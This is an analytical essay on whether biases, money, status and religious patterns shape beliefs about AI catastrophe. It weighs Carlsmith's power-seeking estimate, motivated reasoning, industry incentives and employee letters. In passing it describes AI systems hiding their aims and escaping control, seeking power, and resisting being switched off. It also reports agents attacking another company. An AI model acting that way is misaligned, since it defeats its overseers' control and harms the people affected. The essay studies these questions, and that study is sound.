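People pay more attention to bad news than to good. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed a news site's experiments with more than 100,000 headline versions and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. This is good evidence from real behaviour, and it supports the complaint about killer robots. But it concerns what people choose to read, so it is more relevant to how prominent AI catastrophe is in the news than to what researchers believe.

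Optimism bias, by contrast, is supposed to make people underestimate risk. In a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein, students on average thought themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes such as divorce or a heart attack. Many later studies found the same pattern, but Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that part of it may be a statistical artefact. If 5 per cent of people will get a disease, the other 95 per cent are right to say that their chances are below average.

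Even if the bias is real, it doesn't fit extinction well. Weinstein's students thought they would be luckier than other people, but extinction would kill everyone. The bias fits AI developers better, since a developer could agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still think her own company's system is safer than its rivals'. She may also overestimate her influence over what happens. Ellen Langer, who named this the illusion of control in 1975, found that people demanded far more money for a lottery ticket they had picked than for one handed to them.

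### Do people imagine AI as too human?

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living things, with motives such as anger or fear. Psychologists have repeated the result many times. People who see intentions in moving shapes will probably also see them in a chatbot.

Critics suspect that attributing human traits to machines inflates the perceived risk, because people imagine that a clever machine will want to dominate others as an ambitious person might. PauseAI thinks this habit shrinks the perceived risk, because people expect a very intelligent machine to be wise and kind as well, and so underestimate how hard it is to make AI systems share human aims.

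A reader who pictures an angry robot may overestimate or underestimate the risk, but either way she has misunderstood the more careful arguments for concern, which don't depend on AI having human motives. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system pursuing almost any long-term objective would have reason to gain power, even if it hated no one, because power helps with most objectives. This argument could still be wrong about how planning systems behave.

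### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 88 students as a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, then asked them to rank statements about her by probability. Eighty-nine per cent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail can make a story more convincing even though it never makes the story more probable.

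People often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They make this mistake much less often when asked how many of 100 women with a given profile fit each description, so Yudkowsky slightly overstates the case when he reports that the effect survived every attempt to explain it away. But the basic result is one of the better-supported ones in this literature, and it extends to forecasts. In the 1980s, professional analysts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than other analysts gave to a break in relations for any reason.

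Stories of AI catastrophe are often long and detailed. For example, a company builds a powerful system, the system hides its aims and escapes control, and humanity fails to stop it. A reader who finds each step plausible may conclude that the whole sequence is likely. The standard remedy is to list the steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

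Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for the period up to 2070.

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
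| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent, which might surprise someone who found every premise plausible and gave none of them less than 40 per cent. The exercise supports the critics in showing that a story can be believable at every step and still improbable as a whole. But it also shows that at least one prominent advocate of taking the risk seriously had guarded against this error by multiplying the probabilities, and he still considered 5 per cent disturbingly high.

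Carlsmith warned readers not to put too much weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the overall risk ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind, which roughly fits the availability heuristic. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

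### Splitting a claim into stages

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make an estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses three ways it might affect his own result.

People may underestimate a risk that involves several steps if they judge each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an outsider needs to win three elections in a row to become a party's candidate, and a commentator gives him a 30 per cent chance in each. Multiplying these gives him less than a 3 per cent chance of becoming the candidate. But an outsider who has already won twice has shown that voters like him, so his chances in the third election are much better than 30 per cent. If his chances are 30, 60 and 80 per cent, the result is 14 per cent. Similarly, in a world where badly designed AI systems have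 already caused a trillion dollars of damage, many safeguards have failed, and a forecaster has to imagine that world before estimating what happens next.

The number of steps can also affect the final estimate. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 80 per cent likely. If they give 80 per cent to each step, six steps yield 26 per cent, ten yield 11 per cent and twenty yield about 1 per cent. A sceptic can therefore make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Small errors in the steps also compound. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives an overall probability of 12 per cent, while lowering them by ten points gives 2 per cent.

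Finally, a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, companies might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound for catastrophes of this type, and suggests adding a percentage point or two for other routes. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, and that humanity could die out in many ways. If humanity faced seven independent dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 52 per cent.

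Reassuring stories also depend on several steps. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says a technology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first, prevent it from spreading, and keep doing so until there is a defence against every attack. If any of those steps fails, so does the reassurance. Whether survival or catastrophe requires more conditions to be met depends on facts about AI and institutions, and we can't settle it by citing the conjunction fallacy or the multiple-stage fallacy.

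Carlsmith tried to address the multiple-stage objection by restating his argument with fewer premises, restating it again in terms of things going well, and adjusting his probabilities until the versions agreed. This is a sensible consistency check, but he admits that it does little to remove bias from someone already used to thinking in six steps. He also notes that merging the steps can hide how many things the argument requires. The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise figure of 5 per cent, but it is not by itself a reason to believe 50 per cent.

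### Large numbers and fast growth

In the best-known demonstration of scope insensitivity, researchers asked people how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In other studies, people respond somewhat to scale, but usually far less than proportionally. Yudkowsky cites a drinking-water study in which a 600-fold increase in the risk of death only quadrupled what people would pay to remove it.

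PauseAI applies this to AI by arguing that a 1 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths should matter as much as the certain deaths of 80 million people. The bias would affect how people rank the risk, but not necessarily how likely they think it is. It may explain little even about the ranking, since participants in Coleman and colleagues' study kept their priorities after the scale of extinction became more vivid to them. People can also be insensitive to the size of probabilities. If one in a thousand and one in a million both feel like "a small chance" to a donor, she may overrate a remote danger. Insensitivity to the size of numbers could therefore push her towards prioritising AI or away from it.

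Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a steeply rising series of numbers, and most guessed far too low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work that finds the same error among highly educated people, even those who know about the bias. If some measure of AI ability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in the first year and 512-fold in three years. A person who expected each year to add as much as the first would predict only 22-fold growth over the three years.

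Underestimating exponential growth would lead people to dismiss rapid AI timelines too easily, provided that growth continues at the same rate. But growth that looks exponential often slows down, and someone who extends the curve regardless will overestimate the danger. An AI system's high score on a test of abilities also does not measure the chance of catastrophe. Psychologists can show that people extrapolate badly in experiments that supply a series and a rule for continuing it. Nobody knows the rule for AI, so only evidence about AI can show what people should have predicted.

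### Thoughts of death and messages about extinction

According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by defending their self-esteem and cultural values. In an experiment published in 1989, Arizona judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution in a hypothetical case. Those who had first answered questions about their own deaths set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

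Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people will reject warnings about human extinction. This goes far beyond the result with the judges, who punished a stranger more harshly but never had to evaluate a warning. The theory's experimental record is also poor. In Klein and colleagues (2022), 21 laboratories tried to repeat another well-known study, in which thinking about death increased Americans' preference for an author who praised their country over one who criticised it. With more than 2,000 participants, they found little or no effect, although some supporters of the theory dispute the analysis. This bias has the weakest support of those that people say shrink the perceived risk from AI.

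The same team did test which warnings people find persuasive. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would move them to act, for example by signing a petition. The survey used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

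The test is good evidence that these three messages about extinction were less persuasive than messages about jobs. It doesn't show that they had no effect, because the method only compares messages with one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may have persuaded people. The test also doesn't measure how likely respondents thought extinction was, or why they preferred other messages. They may have avoided thinking about death, doubted the claim, or thought that a petition could protect jobs but not the species.

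Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they drew their psychological explanation from other fields and did not test it on AI. They are also campaigners. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the team wants to mobilise the public around everyday harms in the hope that the resulting laws will also guard against catastrophe. The survey result suits that strategy because it suggests that warning of extinction is not enough to mobilise people. Their stake in the issue shows more in how they explain the result. Because they believe the risk is real, they treat the public's indifference as a psychological barrier, and suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. A critic who thinks the risk is fanciful likewise uses psychology to explain the safety community's alarm.

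### Adding up the biases

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the evidence justifies a 5 per cent estimate of the risk, but films double a person's odds, raising her estimate to 9.5 per cent. If normalcy bias then cuts those odds by two-thirds, her estimate falls to 3.4 per cent, which is too low. If it cuts them by only a quarter, her estimate falls to 7.3 per cent, which is still too high. To know whether people overestimate or underestimate AI risk on balance, researchers would need to measure how much each bias affects this particular judgement in the group they want to explain, and how the biases combine. When Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, he noted that no experiments existed on the psychology of existential risk. Studies since then have mostly measured how people value and rank extinction, and they don't provide these measurements of bias.

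Psychologists could tell that people misjudged causes of death because they had death statistics to compare with people's estimates, but nobody has the corresponding figure for AI catastrophe. Even a good experiment might show that a film raises people's estimates from 5 to 10 per cent, but it could not show which figure is closer to the truth. The film might have exaggerated the danger, or it might have corrected people's failure to imagine it.

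A list of biases is also easy to use selectively. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to biased reasoning because they had more counterarguments to use against claims they disliked. He warns that learning about biases can do the same harm, and that any true but uncomfortable idea will seem to match at least one bias. He advises finding the factual error before diagnosing the person who made it. This is fair advice, although Yudkowsky has a position to defend, and it doesn't justify ignoring a bias that has visibly affected an argument.

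Some biases can be detected without knowing the true probability. The conjunction fallacy, for example, breaks a rule of logic. If a forecaster gives 10 per cent to extinction from AI through one particular chain of events and 8 per cent to extinction from AI by any route, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The same is true if a sceptic gives catastrophe a 1 per cent chance when he estimates it in twenty steps and a 20 per cent chance when he estimates it in three. Yudkowsky also found an error in one of his own forecasts before the outcome was known. He had once claimed a 90 per cent chance that people would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, most probably around 2018. By 2008 he considered the statement "complete gibberish", because he could see that he had no basis for such precise numbers.

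## Do money, status or the wish to matter shape the belief?

Many people who argue about AI catastrophe have a personal stake in how seriously others take the risk. A safety researcher has a job because other people take the danger seriously. An engineer at an AI company may own shares that would lose value if governments took it seriously enough to stop her work. Critics suspect that people in the worried communities believe in the danger partly because the belief brings them money, status or a sense of purpose. People in those communities often suspect their critics of similar motives.

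### How a wish affects reasoning

Psychologists call the influence of wishes on reasoning "motivated reasoning". In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a conclusion accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Their wish affects which memories they search, which rules of evidence they apply and how hard they look for flaws. A student who wants to believe he will do well, for example, may remember more of his successes than his failures. People feel objective because their case seems reasonable, and they don't notice that they also know enough to argue the opposite.

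In one of Kunda's experiments, people were less convinced by a health warning when they had something serious to lose if it was true. They read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Men's consumption made no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as women had.

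Unwelcome evidence can still change people's minds. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Both sides criticised the methods of the study they disagreed with, for instance because the sample was too small, and both ended up with more extreme views. But after reading only one study, and before seeing any criticisms of it, all the participants moved towards its conclusion. Kunda inferred that people refute evidence they dislike if they can, and otherwise accept it.

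A wish can even improve someone's reasoning. In another experiment, participants estimated how likely it was that a witness was right to say that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. People should consider how common green cars are, but they usually don't. Participants who answered as if they were the lawyer for the green car company did consider it. An interested party may therefore find a sound argument that neutral people have missed.

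### What would show that a wish is responsible?

A safety researcher who finds ten faults in a reassuring paper about AI and none in an alarming one may be protecting her career. She may also have good reason to check a result more carefully when it conflicts with everything else she has read. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes this as a problem for the whole field. What people want to be true is usually also what they already believe, so both explanations predict the same behaviour.

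Researchers can partly separate the effects of people's beliefs from those of their wishes. In a 2024 experiment by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a made-up study, some without knowing its results. Both their beliefs and their wishes affected their judgements. Even this design is not conclusive, as Hutmacher and colleagues point out, since a person may have formed the earlier belief because she wanted it to be true.

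A similar experiment could test the claims about AI. Researchers could write two versions of a study on whether AI systems resist being switched off, with identical methods but opposite results, and show each participant one version. If motivated reasoning affects both groups, safety researchers will rate the methods lower when the result is reassuring, and AI company engineers will rate them lower when it is alarming. These gaps should be larger than participants' prior beliefs can explain, and should disappear when participants rate the methods without seeing the results.

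Another approach is to change the incentives. Hutmacher and colleagues report that paying people to be accurate reduces motivated reasoning to some degree. Researchers can't pay forecasters for being right about extinction, but they could pay for accurate forecasts of next year's AI capabilities and see whether either side becomes less extreme. They could also follow people who change jobs. If engineers' estimates of the risk fell after they joined an AI company and rose after they left, income or workplace would be a likely cause, although some might have moved because their views were already changing.

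No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind on effective altruists, rationalists or AI safety researchers. The closest study is a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which 77 per cent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers gave noticeably different answers from academics and engineers. Motivated reasoning could explain that difference, but so could worried people choosing to work on safety.

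In *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, Zhang (2021), an effective altruist, looked for examples of motivated reasoning within the movement. He called his argument "half-baked at best" and warned that his desire to find evidence had biased his selection of it. His post is useful as an insider's suspicion, but it can't show how common the problem is.

There are still good reasons to expect some motivated reasoning here. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, it is especially common when information is ambiguous, and more likely when a belief is central to someone's identity. Daily life limits it, since a person who wrongly believes she is a gifted athlete will soon lose a race, but someone who misjudges the risk of extinction in either direction gets no such correction. Expertise does not reliably protect against it either. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*,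 Dan Kahan, who studies how people evaluate evidence, notes that scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion. He adds that anyone who sees this only in opponents may be doing it too.

### Profit, attention and commitment

The AI researcher Andrew Ng listed motives for warning of AI catastrophe in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch. He argued that companies training large models had used fear of AI to press governments for rules that would burden their competitors, including those who release models for anyone to download. He also said that some entrepreneurs used the danger to attract investors, on the reasoning that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. In his account, warnings are also an easy way to get attention, and they let a company or legislator pose as a saviour. Strict laws also create customers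 for businesses that help others comply with them, and Ng thought a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, had this kind of conflict of interest.

Ng also described how people might become more alarmed over time. He had seen people give mild warnings, receive praise or attention, and then give stronger ones. After taking a public position, they might feel obliged to stay consistent with it, a tendency psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

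These are one man's observations, without names or numbers, and most of them concern companies and politicians. They apply less well to effective altruists who give away part of their salaries. Today's salaries and investments also don't explain the first decade or so of the concern, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger in the early 2000s, before there were large language models to sell. Money may still help to sustain the belief, and status could have played a part from the start, because even a small group can offer it to its members.

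The charge that companies want to burden their rivals is easier to examine, because companies take public positions on policy. In July 2026 many technology companies signed a statement supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later, Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban on such models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Distillation helps competitors catch up cheaply, so a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business. A crackdown would also make sense if Anthropic is sincere in its stated fear that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than American companies do. Because the policy suits both Anthropic's interests and its stated beliefs, supporting it reveals less about which matters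 more to the company than supporting a policy that reduced its revenue would.

### Hype and self-deception

An entrepreneur who exaggerates the danger to impress investors may not believe what he says, in which case there is no belief to explain. A scientist who grows more alarmed as people praise her warnings does believe them. Critics often make both accusations at once, but the same person can't be both cynically inventing a danger and sincerely overestimating it.

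In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Victor Kumar, Themelis and their colleagues write that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are not necessarily lying when they make extravagant predictions, and have more likely come to believe their own hype. On this view, profiting from a claim also makes it more pleasant to believe. Audiences should still discount what the executives say, because they benefit when other people believe it.

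Cynicism and self-deception predict different behaviour. A cynic would talk differently in private and drop his warnings once they started to cost him money. A person who has deceived herself would give her family the same warnings, and might save less for a retirement she did not expect to reach. Outsiders rarely see this evidence. Ng himself said that the motives behind a specific person's actions are hard to guess. He therefore prefers to argue about whether a policy would work, and he thinks arguments on the substance ultimately carry the most weight.

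A law professor writing in Flux combined the marketing explanation with the argument that dealing with a distant threat requires less of powerful people than dealing with an immediate one. He was discussing a one-sentence statement, published in 2023 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and signed by several technology executives, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He believed most of the signatories were sincere, but thought the statement also served the industry for this reason. Correcting biased systems or compensating displaced workers costs money now, whereas he expected efforts to reduce the risk of extinction to consist mainly of vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

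He also called "doomsaying" great marketing. A business that hears AI could end the world may conclude that it should start using AI before its competitors do, and a government may conclude that it must not let China get ahead. As evidence of insincerity, he pointed out that Altman had signed the statement but also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. That does look like supporting safety only when it doesn't burden the company, but a person who fears extinction can consistently oppose a law that he thinks would do little to prevent it.

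The claim that distant threats cost companies little was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Taking loss of control seriously can therefore be expensive. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company, so the pause doesn't show what it would sacrifice to prevent a danger that had not yet appeared.

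### The wish to have been right

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport argues that rationalists spent years exploring what would happen if someone built a machine much cleverer than people. When ChatGPT came out and rapid progress suddenly seemed possible, they went from asking "if" to asking "when". Newport thinks that after worrying about this for so long, they could not resist believing that events had proved them right and that they might be the ones to save humanity.

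This is a plausible use of Kunda's theory, since people who have given decades to a neglected cause would surely like to have been right. But ChatGPT was also new evidence about what machines could do, and people with no wish to be vindicated changed their minds as well. Hinton left Google in 2023 and, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts, said he was concerned about the potentially devastating effects of its AI systems. He had spent his career developing the methods behind those systems, so if he is right about the danger, he helped to create it, which he is unlikely to have wanted to believe.

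Newport's account also relies on his view that the rationalists had no good evidence. He wrote that nobody knew how to make AI systems that could build cutting-edge AI systems themselves, and that the best coding models struggled to go much beyond basic demonstrations. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a statement that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The companies may be wrong, but Newport can no longer treat the idea as one that only long-time believers take seriously.

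A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments under the essay. He argued that researchers might invent another method within 20 years, and that people routinely plan for things that may or may not happen in that time, such as retirement. He also thought Newport had misread the remark that best supported Newport's diagnosis, Yudkowsky's comment in an interview that he "had to tell these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". Newport took this to mean that only the original believers deserved a hearing. The researcher read it as a complaint about newcomers who assume that if language models can't reach superintelligence, nothing can. Newport had argued publicly that progress was stalling, so he too had a position to defend.

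A person can also want a problem to be real because it is fascinating. A mathematician may find the problem of controlling a mind cleverer than their own more appealing than that of distributing bed nets. Kahan mentions research in which scientists favoured evidence for conclusions they found exciting, so the suspicion is reasonable. But fascination can affect what people work on without affecting how likely they think a catastrophe is. Volcanologists' fascination with volcanoes, for example, is no reason to distrust their eruption forecasts. To support the claim of bias, critics would need to show that people who find AI safety interesting give higher estimates of the risk than equally informed people who find it dull.

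### Long arguments leave more room for wishes

Each step in a long argument for AI catastrophe requires a judgement that a person's wishes could influence. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that long chains of hypotheticals leave room for self-serving motives. A follow-up, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025), concludes that it is prudent for outsiders to any community to become more reluctant to accept an argument as its chain of reasoning gets longer.

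As with Carlsmith's premises, small distortions compound across the steps of an argument. If an unbiased person gave each step a 70 per cent chance and someone who wants the conclusion gave each 77 per cent, the difference at any one step would be too small to notice.

| Steps in the argument | Wants it to be false (63% per step) | Unbiased (70% per step) | Wants it to be true (77% per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
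| 2 | 40% | 49% | 59% |
| 5 | 10% | 17% | 27% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 7.3% |

The believer's estimate is about a fifth too high after two steps and more than two and a half times the unbiased figure after ten. A sceptic who shades each step down by the same amount ends up, after ten steps, at about a third of the unbiased figure. So when an argument has many steps, there is reason to distrust a precise estimate from anyone who cares about the answer, including an estimate that the risk is negligible.

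The advice to outsiders is sensible when they can't check the steps themselves, because an insider may have spent years finding the most persuasive version of each step. But it would lead them to reject some true warnings, because the case for acting on a new danger often takes longer to explain than the case for carrying on as before. Most of Leibo's co-authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if people took fewer elaborate warnings about AI seriously. That isn't a reason to reject their point, and the follow-up describes the arguments for reducing existential risk as compelling.

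### Motives for dismissing the danger

In its simplest form, motivated reasoning should make people doubt that AI will kill them. The women who doubted the article on caffeine had received bad news about themselves, and extinction is worse news. Believers also tend to like technology, and many hope that advanced AI, if it goes well, will cure diseases and greatly extend their lives, so they have a strong reason to want it to be safe. Anyone who attributes this concern to the wish for a job or a mission has to assume that it outweighs believers' wish to live and see their children grow up. It might, since a salary is immediate and extinction is abstract, but no one has measured whether it does.

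AI developers resemble the heavy caffeine users more than the general public does, because if the warnings are right, they may have to abandon a lucrative product or accept that their work endangers others. An early study found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. Kunda cautioned that the smokers may have thought smoking safer to begin with, and the people who choose to build AI could likewise be those who already thought it safer.

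Another motive is to avoid looking foolish to colleagues. For years, a computer scientist who said that AI might kill everyone risked sounding like a crank, so it was more comfortable to find the arguments weak, or at least to keep quiet about them. In companies whose leaders discuss the danger openly, employees may now feel pressure to agree.

Both sides make these accusations. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI risk, includes six speakers who said complacency and denial were delaying safety work. They argued in part that researchers and institutions avoid or deny risks they find unsettling. One speaker attributed talk of existential risk to men's anxiety about their status. These numbers show who made which accusation in one collection of arguments, but not whether the accusations are true.

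Critics of AI may also be motivated by the threat it poses to their livelihoods. Kumar and colleagues, professors and students in a Boston University research group, argue that writers, artists and academics are accepting weak arguments against AI because they are anxious and angry about it. AI is taking work from freelance writers and illustrators, and it may make academics' hard-won knowledge less valuable. They cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Opposing AI also signals solidarity in some circles, and people who disagree risk mass criticism.

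Kumar and colleagues' best example is the common criticism that a question to a chatbot uses ten times as much energy as an internet search. They reply that both amounts are tiny. By their estimate, a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes a year, some 1,300 times as much. Hutmacher and colleagues describe this way of reasoning, in which people choose the comparison that suits their preferred conclusion. But Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the same critics reason more carefully about technologies they like. They also say that a motive does not refute an argument, and that the people under threat may understand the damage better than anyone else.

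Their essay is mainly about the complaints that chatbots are unreliable, polluting and built on theft. It includes extinction among the better reasons to worry, but doesn't directly explain why people dismiss that risk. A novelist who fears for her income might dismiss talk of superintelligence because it makes the product sound impressive, or she might welcome it as another argument against the companies. The table shows how four people could each have motives on both sides.

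| Person | Reasons to want the danger to be real | Reasons to want it to be unreal |
|---|---|---|
| AI company executive | It makes the product sound powerful and may justify rules that hinder rivals | It threatens profits and makes her partly responsible |
| Safety researcher | It gives her a job, standing and a mission | She wants to live and hopes to benefit from advanced AI |
| Long-time advocate | Events would prove him right | He would like his family to survive |
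| Writer or academic critic | It is another argument against a threat to her work | It would mean that AI is as capable as its sellers claim |

Knowing a person's job is not enough to tell whether her wishes push her, on balance, toward the belief or away from it. A critic who lists only the reasons on one side is assuming the answer.

### People who resign

People's conduct is better evidence of their motives than speculation, particularly when they give something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose equity as a result, which by his estimate was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, although OpenAI later said it would not take it back. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic early in his career. Hinton gave up less by leaving Google, since he was 75.

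Someone who is ready to lose most of his wealth probably believes his warnings and isn't issuing them for money. Resignations are therefore good evidence against the hype explanation for the people who resign. They are much weaker evidence against status or the wish to matter as motives, because someone who leaves with a public warning may gain attention and admiration for his courage. They also don't show that the warning is correct, since people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

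Resignations also don't show what other employees think. Some who stay may consider the danger remote. Others may agree with those who left but believe they can do more good from inside, and their salaries give them a reason to believe this.

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a stated limit ahead of a customer. But a company could refuse both uses without believing that AI might cause extinction.

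### The employees' letter and the companies that endorsed it

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI capabilities might soon develop faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later counted 1,324. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed.

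The letter's signatories earn their living from AI, and slower development could reduce the value of their shares. Their support for the letter is therefore some evidence against the view that financial interest makes people inside the industry dismiss the danger. One signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, wrote that any company or country acting in its own interest will by default want to "push the accelerator all the way down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

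But signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. The signatories kept their jobs, many of their bosses signed too, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also disagreed with one another. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the supportive blogger thezvi praises the wording because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks, and notes that it doesn't spell out the existential threats. He still concludes that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next, which the signatures don't establish. Google and Meta alone employ far more people than signed, and nobody knows why the others didn't sign.

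The companies' own support is harder to interpret. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing AI development and that Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement on the need for tools to do so. Meta declined to comment. OpenAI and Anthropic kept building more powerful systems. A cynic would call this hypocrisy and see the endorsements as an easy way to look responsible while putting off any real restriction.

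Another explanation is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each rather both slow down than both race. If one slows down alone, it loses customers and researchers to the other, and the danger remains. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both end up with the outcome they like less. A company in that position could sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first, but it could also say and do the same things if it wanted no slowdown at all.

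If governments offered an agreement that bound everyone, a sincere company would probably accept the same inspections and limits as its rivals, while an insincere one would probably seek exemptions or find fault with every draft. OpenAI has so far supported pacing only "at some point in the future".

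## Is the concern a secular version of end-times religion?

Financial motives explain little of the worry about AI that existed before there was money in it. Some critics think religion explains more. Many Christians have expected a final crisis, a judgement and a new world for the saved. Several scholars see the same pattern in atheists' predictions that a superintelligent machine will either destroy humanity or make it immortal. If the comparison holds, the belief may come more from an old story, or from the needs that story meets, than from evidence about computers.

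### What the scholars compared

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world with popular science books on robotics and AI. He found three elements in both: alienation from the world as it is, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In the AI books, people escape their bodies by copying their minds into machines, and become immortal because the copies can be copied again. In Geraci's reading, their authors relied on evolution rather than God to bring this future about. An extract from his later work, published by ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, traces the promise of technological salvation to Christian theology and the anxieties of the Cold War.

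Geraci was writing about enthusiasts, who looked forward to intelligent machines. His comparison fits them better than it fits a safety researcher who expects AI to kill everyone, because she doesn't expect a heaven to follow. She may think that a well-designed AI would bring something like heaven, but nothing in her view guarantees it.

The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day conference of about 60 transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. One speaker called for "phasing out suffering". When Singler suggested to a group there that their search for the ultimate good sounded like talk about a god, they strongly denied it. She also read LessWrong, where a member argued in 2010 that a future AI might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, which became known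 as Roko's Basilisk, saying that it had caused some readers "actual psychological damage". Other members compared it to Pascal's wager and to Sunday school. Singler points to a tension between these communities' open atheism and their return to religious themes.

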